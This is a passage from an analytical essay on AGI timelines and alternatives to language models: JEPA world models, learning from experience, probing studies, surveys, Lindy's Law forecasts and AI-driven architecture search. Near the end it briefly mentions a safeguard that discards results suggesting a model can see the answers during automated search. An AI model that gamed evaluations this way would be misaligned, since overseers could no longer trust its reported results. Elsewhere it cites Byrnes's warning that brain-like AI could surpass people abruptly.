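Meta, not AMI Labs, produced V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA, although LeCun and AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat both worked on V-JEPA 2. AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that Rabbat said AMI was still in a research phase and had no plans to announce products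 or dates. AMI doesn't seem to have shown a working system of its own yet.

LeCun also expects these models to be easier to control. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that when people give them goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". The robot planner does work only towards the photograph, but a photograph of a cup on a shelf doesn't specify what the arm must avoid knocking over on the way.

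### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used up most of the human text that could improve a strong model, and that this text cannot contain theorems and technologies that no one has discovered yet. They expect agents to overcome these limits by acting and learning from the resulting data, which keeps improving as the agents do.

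"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes four changes to how AI agents learn. Agents should learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. They should act through software, sensors and machines as well as text. Their rewards should come from the results of their actions, and they should be free to develop ways of reasoning that don't copy human thought.

Silver and Sutton's most distinctive argument is about rewards. When an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it, the model learns what experts approve of and can't discover a better approach that they undervalue. Silver and Sutton would instead reward a health assistant for changes in the user's sleep, resting heart rate and activity. The user would still set the goal, and a separate network would learn from the user's feedback which measurements to reward.

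A historical example illustrates the risk of imitation. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got from spirits to mechanics by testing their ideas against the world.

Sutton's own objection to language models goes further. His lecture slides define goals in terms of experience, and knowledge as the ability to predict experience. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a model trained on text predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen. In pretraining, the model's output has no effect on the text it is trained on next, so it gets no feedback on whether acting on its prediction would have worked. He also doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world.

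Patel suggested that imitation could give a model a good starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton replied that a starting point is good only relative to some standard of truth, and that pretraining has none.

Go offers some support for Sutton. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat an earlier version, which had started from human games, by 100 games to none. But StarCraft II, a much more complicated video game, offers evidence against his view. Silver's team at DeepMind first trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, to imitate human players, because random play almost never leads to a sensible strategy. Most work outside games is closer to StarCraft in this respect, and it usually has no perfect simulator to practise in.

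### What Ineffable Intelligence has published

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives the company's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and learning from experience to a renewable one, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

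Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April (Kahn, 2026). Three of its six new co-founders worked on AlphaStar. In June it chose Google Cloud for its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026). The company works in secrecy and doesn't appear to have published any technical results, so the case for its approach still rests on its founders' earlier work.

### Language models that act on software

Language models already get some of what Silver and Sutton want. RLVR on programming tasks, for example, rewards a model according to what its code does. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their essay that coding models now rely more on running code and observing the outcome, and that agents have begun operating computers.

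| What Silver and Sutton want | What current language models do |
|---|---|
| Learning over years | Training tasks are separate, and the weights normally stay fixed after release |
| Action in the world | Agents run programs and operate computers, but few control machines |
| Rewards from consequences | Tests and proof checkers provide them for some tasks, while people or other models judge the rest |
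| Reasoning that doesn't copy people | Models start from human text, and reinforcement learning then changes how they reason |

Sutton's point about goals and feedback therefore applies to pretraining but only partly to a finished model. The main thing a finished model lacks is learning that continues after release. Silver and Sutton do not commit to one method for this, because they count both adapting within the context window and changing the weights as learning. They believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is a strong enough foundation, so their essay does not call for a new kind of network.

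### World models inside language models

The other reply is that predicting text can require a model of what the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from random legal games, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to suggest a legal move more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even after openings the researchers had left out of training.

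The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal vectors. The probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent when the transformer's weights were random. A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so they also edited the vectors to change the colour of a disc, and the transformer's suggested moves changed to fit the altered board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a much simpler probe works if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

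Later tests found that such internal models can be patchy. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for New York taxi journeys. The models almost always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours at 1 per cent of the turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds. Models trained on random journeys, which covered more of the city, handled detours better than models trained on the shortest routes.

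In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces between them, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. On Othello, their models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. One would expect this from training that rewards only predicting the next move.

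These experiments refute the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a model of the world. They support a weaker version of LeCun's and Sutton's criticism, which is that a model may learn only as much about the world as its predictions require. The experiments all used small transformers trained on a single subject, so they don't show how complete the internal models of today's large systems are.

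### Direct comparisons

Meta researchers tested a JEPA against general language models in 2025. Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed an earlier V-JEPA pairs of videos, one of which broke the laws of physics, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen. They counted the video with the larger prediction error as the one the model had picked as impossible. The model was right 98 per cent of the time on one test, while language models that could process video did little better than chance. On a harder test that Meta released a few months later, most models, including video models, scored close to chance. The language models in these comparisons are now far out of date.

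Most other comparisons involve vision-language-action models, which usually start as models trained on images and text and then learn to control a robot. The table gives success rates in per cent, except in the first row, which shows how often the right action was among the model's five best guesses, averaged over kinds of action.

| Task | Model using JEPA | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a cook's next action one second ahead | V-JEPA 2: 39.7 | PlausiVL: 27.6 |
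| Longer simulated robot tasks | *JEPA Dots* (2026): 64.8 | SmolVLA: 63.0 |
| Put a can in a drawer | *V-JEPA Policy* (2026): 86 | ABot-M0: 74, GR00T N1.6: 13 |
| Put a bottle in a cabinet | V-JEPA Policy: 64 | ABot-M0: 86, GR00T N1.6: 52 |

The first row is the clearest win for V-JEPA 2, since PlausiVL uses a large language model and has eight times as many weights. But the test covers only kitchens and a fixed list of actions. JEPA Dots did about as well as SmolVLA with a sixth as many weights. The last two rows show how much the results depend on the task.

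Combining the two approaches often works well. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's embeddings to a vision-language-action model, which raised its success rate on a set of simulated tasks by 7.4 per cent. On a real robot, the combined model beat the original with a fifth as many demonstrations. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a similar combination used videos of people to learn to try again after a failed grasp. Two established robot models didn't try again. The combination was no better than one of those models at picking up a banana, and both succeeded about half the time. V-JEPA 2 needed a language model to answer questions about videos.

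JEPA has produced small, fast models that are good at predicting movement, but nothing with the range of a language model. Nobody seems to have compared RoboJEPA with a leading language model on the same robot tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 points on the humanoid benchmark, but its tasks and robot were different from RoboJEPA's.

Mathematics provides the closest comparison for learning from experience. Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though some problems took it days. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Those models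 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their success is evidence for using learning from experience in addition to human text rather than in place of it.

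## How soon a new approach could arrive, and whether progress would wait for it

Even if LeCun is right and language models stop short of human-level intelligence, such intelligence could still arrive soon if researchers find a better approach quickly.

### What AI researchers expect

The survey people usually cite comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76 per cent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

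The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a share in that range answered the AGI questions, the 76 per cent figure is based on the answers of between 150 and 260 people.

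The question sets no deadline, and "current approaches" could mean many things, so somebody who thought models lacked only a lasting memory could have given the same answer as somebody who wanted to start again without neural networks. Many respondents did seem to want a large change. In the section on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules to symbols, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning. A few months later, language models wrote gold-medal proofs in ordinary language, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

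O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues published a larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in March 2026. They analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, but they collected them in June and July 2024, before AAAI published its results, and concentrated on risks and benefits. They also criticise surveys that treat researchers as especially able to predict the future. There seems to be no newer survey that repeats AAAI's question, so nobody knows how many of AAAI's respondents have changed their minds since models began solving open problems in mathematics.

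### Alexander's estimate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm. He asks how far back in the history of AI the research leading to AGI would split from the research that led to language models. The milestones he considers are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He thinks LeCun would place the split just before the transformer, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

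To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The formula behind it takes only a few steps. Let T be the number of years since the last advance of a given size, and L the full gap between that advance and the next. If we are looking at a random moment in the gap, the fraction that has already passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if L is at most T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

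1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

This equals 25 per cent when t = T/3 and 50 per cent when t = T. The table applies the formula to four of Alexander's landmarks, but he uses only the transformer and deep learning.

| An advance as large as | Years since the last | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
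| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | About 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | About 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI requires another advance as large as deep learning should give that advance a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the early 2030s. He points out that people who think language models will be enough expect AGI at about the same time.

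### What the estimate depends on

The estimates in the table depend heavily on the choice of landmark. Someone who thinks the missing piece is about as large as written reasoning gets an estimate of months, while someone who goes back to the 1960s for a landmark gets decades. The formula provides no basis for choosing between them, and the two sides disagree mostly about that choice.

The formula also assumes we have no reason to think we are early or late in the gap. But people are asking this question now because language models have become so powerful. If such questions tend to come up soon after a breakthrough succeeds, we are probably early in the gap and the formula is too optimistic. If they tend to come up when the old approach is running into trouble, we are probably late and the formula is too pessimistic.

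The same history can support a much lower estimate. Between 1967 and 2026, Alexander's list has two advances at least as large as the transformer: deep learning and the transformer itself. If such advances arrive at random at that average rate, about one every 30 years, the chance of another within three years is 10 per cent rather than 25. Two events are too few to settle which model is better. In 1970, Lindy's Law would have given even odds of another advance as large as the multi-layer perceptron by 1973, but on Alexander's dates the next one came in 2010. The formula gives a 7 per cent chance of a wait that long, so it is compatible with a wide range of outcomes and this one doesn't refute it.

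Alexander thinks his estimates are, if anything, too slow, because the field now has many more researchers. If research effort doubles every three years and we measure the gap in effort instead of time, the 25 per cent point for another transformer falls from three years to just over one. This assumes that new ideas are as easy to find as they used to be and that the extra researchers are looking for them. Most are probably improving the present approach, although Core Automation, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence exist to look for something else.

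More than one advance may be needed. Hassabis, for instance, expects that one or two will be. If breakthroughs came at random, once every nine years on average, there would be a 28 per cent chance of at least one within three years, but only a 4.5 per cent chance of at least two.

Finally, an invention takes time to become useful. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of those years went into scaling up, and that companies now have enough computing power to test a new idea at full size straight away. He is probably right about the computing power, but developers also have to adapt their software and post-training. This caused trouble even for Olmo Hybrid, which changes only part of the transformer. A method that departs further from the transformer would probably need more of this work, however much computing power is available.

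On the other hand, the next major method may already exist, as attention did before the transformer. If a method such as test-time training turns out to be what is missing, it only needs further development.

### If scaling stalled

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on Lindy's Law. He says companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, and then scaling would continue from where it left off. If he is right, the best forecast is to extrapolate the current trend, whether or not language models can sustain it throughout.

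Something like this may have happened already on a smaller scale, when reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept OpenAI's models improving, with no obvious pause from the outside, while its pretraining barely advanced. However, reinforcement learning was an extra training stage for the same kind of network, and that is much easier to adopt than a new kind of network.

This argument also weakens his first one. If companies avoid new paradigms while scaling works, then having more AI researchers does less to bring the next paradigm closer. The proposals companies would turn to, such as HOPE, have been tested only on small models.

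Funding for a new approach might also run short. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a technical plateau and tighter credit among the conditions that could cause another AI winter, a period in which progress and funding fall sharply. Companies have borrowed and raised huge sums on the expectation that AI will keep improving, so a visible stall could cut the research budget just when they need a new approach.

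There is less reason to expect progress to resume at the same rate, because the move from LSTMs to transformers changed the rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that nobody can say how much energy, computing power or data an unknown paradigm would need, and calls forecasts beyond such a shift "quite vacuous". Progress after the shift could therefore be faster or slower than the old trend predicts.

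Marcus answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so" during an earlier exchange with Alexander. That answer is compatible with the 2026 argument, which is only that the shift need not take long.

### Byrnes and an abrupt arrival

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks progress after a new approach could be much faster than the present trend. Like LeCun, he expects language models to fall short. In his 2025 essay series "Foom & Doom", he argued that parts of the human brain run a general learning algorithm that nobody has yet reproduced. Language models get most of their ability by imitating people who have already done the learning, whereas a brain-like system would work things out for itself. He thinks that once somebody finds the algorithm, a small team could make it work with far less computing power than today's leading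 models use. The system might look unimpressive until shortly before it surpassed people, so people would not be warned by seeing a long series of gradually better products.

Byrnes also argues that imitation can't produce this kind of learner. In his example, a transformer is trained to copy a chess program's moves at every stage of the program's own training, from beginner to expert. To predict how the program will play after another million games, the transformer would have to work out what those games would teach it. In practice, the only way to find out is to play the games and update the program's weights. A fixed model can therefore copy the stages it has seen but can't continue the learning beyond them.

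This is a good argument against getting open-ended learning from imitation alone. It applies less to models that also train by reinforcement learning, as the leading ones do, or to systems that keep notes and write programs as they go. Byrnes doesn't believe post-training can be turned into real continual learning, but that claim requires a separate argument.

AlphaZero is the best precedent for an abrupt rise. It started from random play and overtook the strongest chess program of the time in about four hours of training. But it had a perfect simulator and thousands of specialised chips, and DeepMind had spent years on its predecessors. The continual learning methods described so far have been small, partial improvements. Byrnes could answer that none of them is the algorithm he has in mind. That may be true, but it makes his prediction hard to test. If he is right, forecasts extrapolated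 from today's models would get the date wrong, and there would be little warning.

### Architectures designed by AI

Both timetables would shorten if AI systems could find the new approach themselves. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt, a system called ASI-Arch that was used to search for better recurrent layers. In each round, one language model proposes a layer and writes its code, others train a small network with it and fix errors, and another analyses the result for use in later rounds. The system can also look up about 150 notes that the researchers prepared from 100 papers. It ranks designs by loss, benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design, all weighted equally.

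The search started small and tested the survivors on larger models:

| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 tested, 1,350 passed |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 tested, 105 kept |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 tested |

Xu and colleagues compared the finalists with DeltaNet, the predecessor of the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid. The best finalist averaged 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, 0.97 points more than DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which people designed, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. On the six tests that were not used in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of only 0.29 points.

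These differences may be too small to mean much. Gated DeltaNet, which was designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it here, mostly because of one test of yes-or-no questions. The text-prediction results are more convincing, since all five finalists had a lower perplexity than DeltaNet on Wikipedia articles. But the finalists trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40 per cent more memory. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same time.

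Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of successful designs kept rising in proportion to the number of experiments. This is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because each success only had to beat the same fixed baseline, and the system built new designs from earlier winners. A language model that sorted the ideas by origin traced about half to the human papers and classed only 6.6 per cent of the ideas in the 105 best designs as original. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same totals of 1,773 and 105, so it doesn't appear to be an independent replication.

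A newer experiment used a much stronger model. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering, and let them share results over 80 rounds. Their starting point was Gated DeltaNet-2. The best design adds a vector c to that layer's matrix S, so that it predicts the value for a key k as roughly

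c + Sk

When the prediction is wrong, the layer first corrects the vector c, which is the same for every key, and then changes the matrix S to fit the remaining error. The vector can hold what a whole passage has in common, so the matrix can be used for details. One copy of Astra introduced the vector, building on a published idea, and others refined it. In one attempt, correcting the matrix before the vector made retrieval worse, so another copy reversed the order.

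Liu and colleagues gave each design the same amount of training computation, which makes their comparison fairer than the one for ASI-Arch. With 1.3 billion weights, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on every group of tests. It scored 54.5 per cent on common-sense questions, compared with 52.7, and lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 16.05 to 15.74. In finding hidden details, the new design led by 21 points in the quick test that guided the search, which used 150 million weights. Its lead fell to 4 points in the full test at that size, and to 0.4 with 1.3 billion weights.

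AI systems can now improve a known kind of layer with little help, but the gains are modest and the largest models in either experiment are tiny by current standards. Qwen 3 8B was trained on more than 400 times as many tokens as Liu and colleagues' winning model. Both teams also searched within one family of layers and did not change the learning method.

Finding a new way of learning would be harder to automate. The current searches work because software can train a small model and score a new layer quickly. There is no equally quick test of whether a system would keep learning from a job for six months, and a small model may not reveal an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's did. Safeguards against cheating can also discard a real breakthrough. ASI-Arch automatically rejects any design whose training loss is more than 10 per cent below the baseline, because such a result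 usually means that the model can see the answers.
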